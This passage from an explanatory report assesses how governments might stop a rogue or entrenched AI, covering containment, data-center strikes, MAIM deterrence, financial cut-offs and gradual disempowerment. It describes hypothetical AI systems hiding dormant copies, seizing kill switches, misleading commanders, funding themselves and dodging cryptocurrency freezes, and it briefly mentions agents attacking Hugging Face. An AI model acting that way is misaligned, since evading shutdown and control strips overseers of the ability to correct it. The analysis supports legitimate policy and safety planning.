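Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI are both speculative. Digital vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A hunter/killer AI would have to be a skilled attacker and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep it obedient could also make it lose to an unrestricted opponent. But it would have an advantage in computing power, because governments could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered devices it had broken into.

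Either version could cause damage itself. Digital vermin would take processing power from a hospital's computers as well as from the AI hiding on them, and a hunter/killer AI that escaped human control would be a second rogue AI. A built-in kill switch would reduce the danger, but the first rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Vermeer nevertheless considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests using it first, then restricting the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Specialised AI would come first because a hunter/killer AI would need a network to reach the copies.

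Vermeer concludes that the existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He calls his analysis preliminary, and nobody has tested any of the three options for this purpose. He recommends that governments plan with their partners in advance so that they can respond with many local and national measures instead of a single drastic act by one country. Above all, he recommends preventing such a crisis.

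### Why containment doesn't finish the job

If one of these measures stops the AI from acting freely, Gruetzemacher calls the result containment. Before people restore what they have shut down, he wants a second step, threat neutralization, in which they remove the remaining copies or make them harmless. Any dormant copies would make that difficult.

A dormant copy loses almost nothing by waiting, while every day without power or the internet harms people. Gruetzemacher expects that the AI would probably give no sign of its presence, so people would be strongly tempted to restore services.

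Searchers would have to be extraordinarily thorough. If they have the same independent chance *q* of finding each of *n* copies, then

*chance that no copy remains = q^n*

If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, they would find all of them only about 37 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of finding them all, they would need to reduce the chance of missing any given copy to about 1 in 20,000. Both figures assume that each copy is found or missed independently. In practice, a search that missed one hiding place would miss every copy hidden in the same way, so the odds of finding every copy could be better or much worse than calculated here.

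Gruetzemacher proposes that data centers restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until people have checked them. He thinks hunter/killer AI would be more useful in this step than for containment, because such AI can't immediately cut a rogue system off from the machines and power it needs. The most reliable method would be to replace the computing and network equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage already threatened human survival.

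### What drones did to Amazon's data centers

Vermeer set missile strikes aside, but a war has since provided some evidence about limited attacks on data centers. In early March 2026, Iran responded to US and Israeli attacks by firing missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states. Drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

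AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that the others can take over when one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. As a result, the usual backup plans failed and there were outages across AWS's main services there.

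The table uses AWS's own updates, as reported in Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* and Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Bahrain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | One zone damaged | Two data centers hit |
| April | A second zone disrupted, and the whole region offline | Still disrupted |
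| April 30 | AWS expects restoration to take several months | AWS expects restoration to take several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in this region lost; next update due in early 2027 | Data held only in one zone lost; work continues on the other two |

Many of the services that had run in these buildings recovered much sooner. The ride-hailing app Careem and several payment companies were soon working again, according to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM. EnterpriseAM moved its own website to another AWS region and restored the missing data from its systems. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved out before the second zone failed in April. AP reported that the disruption was local and limited, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world.

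The strikes therefore did lasting damage to buildings and to data that nobody had copied, but much less to services with a copy elsewhere. An AI that had spread would have such copies. There were only a few strikes, by a country that wasn't trying to stop an AI, so we can't tell from them what a campaign against hundreds of sites would do. But they suggest that attackers would have to hit nearly every site before the owner or the AI could move anything.

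Owners can also learn from an attack. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. The Emirates were considering spreading a planned 5,000 MW campus across the country. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that officials there had hinted at building underground.

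### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Attacking data centers would work much better before any copies of the AI had left them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that governments would threaten each other with such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might gain enough power to dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has a reason to sabotage the project, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason not to rush. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured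 destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the situation between the United States and China.

They propose that governments make clear to each other which steps they might take and in what order. The first two columns below summarise these steps, and the third adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | What a government does | What the target would probably notice |
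|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on a developer's staff and facilities | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the weights or secretly spoils the training | Poor results that could have an ordinary cause |
| Overt sabotage | Openly attacks a data center or its power plant through computer networks | An attack, though perhaps not who was behind it |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data center or its power plant | An act of war |
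| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | A war about more than AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because sabotage through computer networks is relatively easy. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and no country could check that the others were complying. A country that feared sabotage would have reason to hold back even without a treaty, and to accept inspections that could show its project was harmless. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, but they don't want the standoff to last for decades.

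Critics have questioned nearly every part of this. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, partly because it is hard to decide when to attack. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves gradually, and no particular day marks the start of a bid for dominance. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but attacking early would make it look like the aggressor.

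Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and separating destabilising projects from ordinary commercial services. They worry most about recursive self-improvement. Focusing on that narrows the problem, but companies also use AI in research on ordinary products, so governments would still have to decide how much use of AI in research to allow.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questions whether a government could see enough of a rival's project to make that decision. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not the computations inside it or a better algorithm in a researcher's notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies and inspections, and perhaps eventually on AI inspectors that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets,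 though they admit this last idea is still speculative. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports the critics on this point, because the company took nine days to discover what its own agents had done to Hugging Face.

A government may also be unable to hit every important target. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that owners can't protect their sites well enough. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They are probably right about one enormous training site. They say much less about spreading the work over many smaller sites, which the Emirates began to consider after a few strikes. If developers learned to train leading models that way, the threat of attack would be a much weaker deterrent.

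The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that governments should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centers far from cities. They note that covert sabotage carries little diplomatic risk because training often goes wrong anyway, so the victim may never notice an attack. But sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival recognises it, and a rival that recognises it may retaliate.

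Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended MAIM against such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. That is a reasonable standard, since a flawed deterrent may still be safer than an unrestrained race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one alternative, in which the United States would become better at withstanding the dangers of advanced AI, however fast it develops, without trying to slow it down.

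MAIM works by influencing governments, so it might prevent a system from being built or make its owners more careful. It offers no obvious way to stop a system that has already escaped, because threatening a data center in one country would not shut down copies running in fifty others.

### Commanders who rely on AI

Any use of force against an AI requires commanders who know what is happening, a way to send their orders, and weapons they control. If the AI they are fighting supplies their intelligence reports or runs their communications network, it could mislead them or block their orders without controlling any weapons. An internet shutdown could also cut commanders off from units that use civilian networks.

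Armed forces are becoming more dependent on AI. The US military was using AWS to run a version of Anthropic's Claude when Iran struck the Gulf data centers, and the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Hendrycks and colleagues say that carefully integrating AI into command and control is increasingly essential for military strength. They want people to keep meaningful control, which they list among the hard problems that technology alone can't solve.

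Their advice makes sense against a human enemy, since slower decisions could lose a war. But a country that follows it may be less able to act against a rogue AI, especially if its armed forces and civilian economy both use the same company's model. The country could reduce this risk by keeping some units, radio links and weapons that work without AI, and by training with them regularly. Those forces would be slower and cost extra, so they would be easy to cut from a peacetime budget.

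### When force would work, and when people would accept it

Force would work best on a contained system, because all the copies are at a few known sites. If the developer is in the same country and refuses to stop, the government can send police or soldiers to switch off the machines. If the developer is abroad, a strike would be hardest to justify at this stage, because it would be an attack on another country over harm that hasn't happened yet. Once the system is out of scope, the harm has happened and the machines' locations are still known, but officials may disagree about who is responsible, as they did in the RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues.

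By the time an AI's copies have done enough damage to make force acceptable, there may be too many targets to hit. The Gulf strikes are direct evidence that services with copies elsewhere can survive the loss of a building. Vermeer's study supports the claim that no existing weapon or shutdown would reliably reach every copy. An entrenched system might also threaten retaliation or interfere with the weapons, though only argument, not evidence, supports this.

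In the gradual scenario, there is no attacker to target. During adoption, soldiers could close data centers, but a legal order would do the same with less harm. Under dependence, an attack would disrupt the hospitals and banks that use those data centers, as happened on a small scale to banking and payments in the Gulf. Soldiers could also target the executives and officials who keep handing decisions to AI, but that would be a coup or a civil war, and whoever won would still face the same pressure to use AI. Under delegation, commanders would choose their targets with help from the systems they were supposed to be restraining. Under displacement, governments that depended on revenue from automated firms would be more likely to send their forces to protect the data centers than to attack them. No event or study has tested the claims about delegation and displacement.

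## Can cutting off money stop AI?

Somebody has to pay for every training run and rented server, so people might be able to stop AI by withholding money. Investors pay for training and data centers years before these earn anything, and customers pay to use the finished models. AI agents also pay for things like server rental, either directly or through people acting for them. Halting investment limits what a developer can build next, while blocking an agent's payments might interrupt what it is doing now.

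### How much developers need investors

OpenAI's plans depend heavily on outside capital. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the company expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, meaning that it would spend that much more than it took in. Computing power and infrastructure would cost about $856 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion for everything else. Investors, lenders and existing cash would therefore have to cover about a quarter of the planned spending:

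*278 / (856 + 262) ≈ 25 percent*

If investment stopped and customers still paid as forecast, OpenAI would have to shrink its plans by up to a quarter, but it wouldn't have to close.

These forecasts change a lot. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, and a year later it expected to burn $25 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2026). By December the estimate was $45 billion, with another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

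Anthropic needs investors much less. Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum on record, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts the company's own proceeds at about $104.8 billion after fees. By the end of June, Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to the prospectus passages that thezvi quotes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found that, apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash.

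### How long the cash would last

If new investment stopped, a company could continue for roughly

*cash in hand / (yearly spending − yearly revenue)*

OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so any estimate needs assumptions. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. If all of that arrived that month, OpenAI had no other money, and it burned its $45 billion evenly over the year, it would have about $88 billion left at the start of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says investors have already provided the first $11 billion of a new funding round, which would bring the total to $99 billion. After burning $40 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have $59 billion. The five-year forecast leaves about $64 billion a year to burn from 2028 to 2030, so the money would run out in late 2028.

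A company that also lost all its customers would run out of money much sooner. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, so its planned spending that year is about $145 billion. At that rate, $99 billion would last eight months. Anthropic's costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they stayed at that level, its June cash and the proceeds of the listing would last about 3.4 years without revenue.

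| Company | If only new investment stopped | If investment and all revenue stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until late 2028 | About 8 months at the spending planned for 2027 |
| Anthropic | No limit in sight at current losses | About 3.4 years at the spending of autumn 2026 |

Anthropic's position could get worse. It has signed contracts for computing power and infrastructure that could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If its spending doubled, its cash would last 1.7 years instead of 3.4. Both companies could make their cash last longer by cutting costs. But a developer that needed money quickly might cut safety research before sales staff, or release a model it would otherwise have held back.

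Bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily stop a model either. The weights might be the developer's most valuable property, so its creditors would want to sell them to another company that could run them.

Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue. If outside investors refused to fund AI, it would hurt these two companies far less than it would hurt OpenAI, and might help them catch up.

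### Would investors refuse?

Investors have recently held back from OpenAI, though for financial reasons rather than opposition to building AI. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, and by December 2 it still hadn't closed the round. Backers complained about the price and the losses, and some thought Anthropic was the better investment.

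A sharp fall in technology shares on November 5 didn't stop Anthropic's listing two weeks later. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that some prospective buyers had lowered their valuation to $1.1 trillion after the fall, but the shares sold at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that investors asked for nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. At face value, Anthropic could have lost about 85 percent of that demand and still sold every share. Investors often ask for more shares than they expect to get, so the true margin was probably smaller.

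Investors can use their money to change a company's behavior when they agree on what they want. In 2025, investors made up to $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round depend on OpenAI restructuring its business by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*. OpenAI restructured that October. Investors could attach a safety condition in the same way. After Anthropic's listing, investors are likely to have more influence by refusing new money than by voting, since the founders hold a majority of the votes.

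### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers can withdraw their money faster than investors can. A campaign called QuitGPT began in January 2026 and grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused because it considered the terms unsafe. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent and downloads fell 13 percent. The organisers claimed 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this included people who had only pledged to quit or shared news of the boycott.

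Alberto estimated that if a much larger boycott led ten million users to leave, and 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4 percent of the $30 billion it then hoped to earn that year. Boycotters may be more likely than other users to have a subscription, but even if all 2.5 million claimed participants had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost only 2 percent of the $30 billion.

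TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users by June. By November, OpenAI claimed nearly 100 million paying subscribers, about twice as many as early in the year. The boycott may have slowed ChatGPT's growth, but it clearly didn't stop it.

Many of those who left switched to another AI company. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store during the boycott. In June, ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 percent for the first time as more people chose Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). This counts as a partial success for the organisers, who had asked people to leave one company, but it would be a failure for anyone campaigning for less AI.

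People who pay for AI often cancel or change provider, according to a study of US card payments by Mark Egan and colleagues, described in Nordqvist (2026), *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Only 2.9 percent of the consumers in the study's main sample were paying for one of four leading services in April 2026, so most people have no subscription to cancel.

Large businesses could do more damage by leaving. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can leave at any time. If the five still account for that share, they pay about $20 billion a year at the October rate of sales. The five companies' boards could decide within a week to leave, but Anthropic could cover the loss from its cash for a decade if it otherwise broke even. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about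 its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much.

### Sanctions, banks and card networks

A bank can close a customer's account, and a card network such as Visa can stop a business from taking card payments through any bank. A government can impose sanctions that require banks to freeze a target's money.

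| Measure | Target | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | WikiLeaks, 2010 | PayPal, Mastercard and Visa all acted within nine days of its release of US diplomatic cables. | It began taking bitcoin in 2011. |
| Account freezes | Protesters in Canada, 2022 | Banks froze roughly 280 accounts within days of an emergency order. | Courts later found the use of emergency powers unreasonable. |
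| Removal from SWIFT, the message network for international bank payments | Seven Russian banks, 2022 | The cut-off took effect ten days after the European Union's decision. | Other Russian banks stayed connected. |

WikiLeaks said the payment ban cost it 95 percent of its revenue, and it temporarily suspended publishing in October 2011, ten months after the ban began. Such a ban can therefore seriously weaken an organisation without any court finding that it broke the law, but the organisation may keep operating for months on its savings.

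All these measures require identifying the target by name. Canadian police gave the banks lists of people, and a sanctions list identifies its targets by details such as aliases and passport numbers. An AI agent has no passport and can't legally open a bank account, so the account it uses belongs to a person or a company. If the account belongs to the agent's developer, the bank knows whom to cut off. If the agent uses the accounts of people who were deceived or hired, the bank has to find each one. Suppose a bank has 20 million accounts, 200 of which serve the agent. A screening program that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would freeze 190 of the agent's accounts and about 20,000 that belong to innocent customers.

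US sanctions law may not cover software that nobody owns. In August 2022 the Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the parts of the code that nobody could change or control, because they were nobody's property. The code kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025. A court might treat a runaway AI differently, especially if it ran on somebody's servers, but Congress would be wise to settle in advance whether sanctions law covers one.

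### When an agent holds cryptocurrency

No bank could close an AI agent's cryptocurrency account if the agent had the only copy of the secret key. A cryptocurrency is recorded in a public record that many independent computers maintain, and whoever has the secret key to an address can spend the money there. A program can use a key as easily as a person can. In 2024, people sent cryptocurrency to a chatbot called Truth Terminal until its holdings were worth more than a million dollars, although its developer controlled the wallet.

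The issuers of some crypto tokens can freeze them. Tether and Circle issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, which they promise to exchange for dollars. Both companies can block an address from sending their tokens. A US law passed in 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders.

| What the agent holds | Who can freeze it |
|---|---|
| Money in a bank account | The bank |
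| USDT or USDC | The issuer |
| Any cryptocurrency in an account at an exchange | The exchange |
| Bitcoin or ether under its own key | Nobody, unless somebody obtains the key |

Even a fast freeze can miss most of the stolen money, as the theft from the exchange Bybit shows. On February 21, 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, and five days later the FBI named North Korea as responsible. Within about two days of the theft, exchanges and issuers, including Tether, had frozen around $43 million. On March 4 Bybit's chief executive said that 77 percent of the money was still traceable, 20 percent could no longer be traced and 3 percent remained frozen. Investigators could follow most of the ether but couldn't stop it from moving.

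Even an issuer can freeze money too slowly. The analysis firm AMLBot found in 2025 that Tether's freezes appeared on the public record before they took effect, in one case 44 minutes earlier. A program watching that record could use the delay to move its money.

An agent still has to find someone who accepts its cryptocurrency. Large exchanges check their customers' identities before paying out dollars, and many hosting companies want a card or a bank transfer. Governments could require hosting companies to identify everyone who rents large amounts of computing power, however they pay. That would probably be more useful than trying to freeze coins that have no issuer.

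### Early and legal, but slow

The main advantage of cutting off money is that people can do it before there is anything dangerous to stop. A lender can refuse to finance a data center that won't open for two years. The lender doesn't need a court order, access to the weights or proof that a model is misaligned. OpenAI already finds borrowing expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and a government could slow it further by discouraging banks from financing data centers. That policy would also be easier to reverse than an attack on a data center.

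It is hard to get enough investors to refuse at once. If one stays away, another can take its place, perhaps from a country that wants more AI. Some of the largest investors, such as Google and Nvidia, are also suppliers with their own reasons to keep investing. Each bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Even if governments made all investors stop, AI companies could continue on their existing cash for between several months and several years. A coordinated halt to investment therefore looks useful for slowing the construction of new data centers, but of almost no help in an emergency.

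### When AI could pay its own way

Cutting off investment is too slow to interrupt a contained system, though it might delay a successor. The developers' accounts support this. Once a system is acting outside its scope, blocking payments helps only if the system is buying something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, so cutting off their money would not have stopped them.

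After copies of an AI have spread, banks and hosting companies could cut off those that rent servers under names someone has linked to the AI. This wouldn't stop copies on hijacked machines, which pay no rent. If an eight-chip server rents for $20 an hour, a copy running on one could cover its rent by earning about $14,400 a month and save anything above that to run another copy. AI-run businesses that did this reliably would have their own resources, which is part of the definition of the entrenched phase. The Bybit case supports the claim that freezes would miss most of these businesses' money, but the other claims here are supported only by argument.

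In the gradual scenario, investors and customers can both withdraw during adoption, although the ChatGPT boycott suggests that many customers would switch to another AI. Once people depend on AI, few customers could leave, and their payments could fund the developers. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so a developer may be able to do without new investors quite early.

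AI-run businesses would probably begin to fund themselves in the delegation phase, when owners let agents set prices, sign contracts and reinvest profits. Banks might also rely on AI to decide which payments to block. In a 2025 trial, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money at first and did better later with a newer model and more tools, but this is only slight evidence of how soon AI-run businesses could fund themselves. In the displacement phase, such businesses would mainly sell to each other, so they could survive even if every human customer stopped paying. Nobody has tested these claims about the last two phases.

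## What happens to the levers once society depends on AI?

Many of the levers described so far work because companies need people as customers and staff, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that when AI can fill these roles instead, people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments through many separate decisions to use AI, each of which seemed sensible at the time.

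### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that large institutions currently serve people fairly well, but that this depends on people's influence over them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because institutions can't run without their work. The unintentional influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

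In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century. People therefore do most of the production and buy most of the output. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that guides what companies make. This change could go unnoticed for a long time, since the economy would grow even if companies were mostly building data centers for one another.

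Culture, which here includes beliefs and customs as well as art, has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful idea could outlast its human followers.

States need people to pay taxes and to staff their offices, police forces and armies. Countries that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have the same effect more widely. Even a dictator depends on officers who could refuse an order, but AI could replace those officers.

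Competition drives all three changes. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people running its defense and administration may fall behind one that automates both.

Using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces wages lost to AI, but it makes citizens depend on the government, and the government depend on the AI companies for revenue. The companies will then have more bargaining power over the next AI law, and citizens will have less. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains more power over what they read.

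All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a hospital that can switch off its AI at any moment but can't treat patients without it has already lost some control.

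### Three ways that dependence disables a lever

First, switching AI off does more harm. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of US medical claims, and its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems to contain the attack. Pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance, and many hospitals could not send bills. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 74 percent reported effects on patient care. These systems were ordinary software, not AI, and the attack itself did some of the damage. But the case shows that a company can still be able to shut its systems down and harm people all over the country by doing so. Nobody had planned for so much of American medicine to rely on one company, because hospitals and insurers had signed up one at a time.

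Dependence also erodes the skills and backup systems that people would need if they switched AI off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients might explain part of the drop.

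Skills can start to disappear before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of radiologists becomes an argument for using AI.

Finally, the people who decide whether to switch off an AI system may get their information from that system. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on figures from a faulty accounting program called Horizon. Judges and juries could acquit, but the courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and defendants had little access to such evidence. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

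Horizon wasn't AI, but officials who rely on AI could make the same mistake about whether an AI system is safe. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Checking the answers may require more AI. Officials might also need AI to carry out their decision, for example to identify every service that uses a faulty model and move its users elsewhere.

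### A hospital network's day without AI

Suppose a hospital network treats 2,400 patients a day, 500 of them urgently, and a regulator asks it to run for one day without AI.

In the adoption phase, AI drafts letters and notes, saving each of the network's 400 doctors half an hour a day. Without it, the doctors together have 200 extra hours of work a day, or about 6 percent of their combined eight-hour shifts. They postpone some letters, and patients barely notice. The network's 120 coordinators still assign patients to beds and doctors by hand, 20 patients each.

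A few years later, in the dependence phase, AI assigns the patients and only 30 coordinators remain. If they were all in practice, they could place 600 patients, which would cover the urgent cases but leave 1,800 others waiting. But 15 of them joined after the change and can place only ten patients each:

*(15 × 20) + (15 × 10) = 450*

Fifty urgent patients now have no bed or doctor. The staff cuts alone would have delayed only patients who could wait, but the loss of practice made the test life-threatening. The regulator still has the authority to order the test, but probably wouldn't.

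In the delegation phase, the network's director asks how many patients the test would kill. The estimate, from the AI that assigns patients, is 40. Nobody on the staff can tell whether the true number is closer to four or 400. The same AI would choose which patients could wait and send out the instructions for working by hand. The director cancels the test. The AI need not have lied, since an honest but cautious estimate would have the same effect. The coordinators also get no practice, so the test will be more dangerous next year.

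### What the adoption figures measure

Most published figures measure how many people use AI, which is weak evidence of whether they could stop. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey, so they don't depend on what AI companies disclose. But a bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot is treated the same in this count as a bank that approves loans with AI.

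The other common figures are self-reported. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, a total that includes people who use it only once a week. Google CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of Google's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers accepted. The share is probably much higher now. Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Neither of the code figures shows who decided what to build, or whether the engineers could still build it without AI.

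Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so anyone who uses this figure to judge how much Anthropic depends on AI is relying partly on AI's own ratings.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would come closer to showing who is in charge, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, or the amount of money it spends without supervision. The most informative measure of dependence itself would be a yearly trial like the one in the hospital example.

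### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity brought little gain in productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults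 used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use a doctor's prescription for antibiotics as one of its signs of sepsis, but a doctor who prescribes them already suspects an infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

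Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a person who has to approve every action will either start approving them without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. But they point to many other ways of keeping control, such as auditing a system, monitoring it for unusual behavior, limiting its access to what it needs, and making its actions reversible. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines. They think companies will mostly want this control for their own sake, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

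The Census figures are consistent with slow adoption across the economy. Anthropic's figures on code suggest that adoption can be very fast in software, where results are easy to test. If so, AI developers, who can most easily stop a model, may come to depend on AI before hospitals do.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction less secure but doesn't refute it, because many people are happy to donate.

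The comparison with electricity also supports part of the opposing argument. Electricity spread slowly and people control it, yet they can't go without it for a week. Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare fallbacks, but it doesn't prevent dependence.

### Would people fight back?

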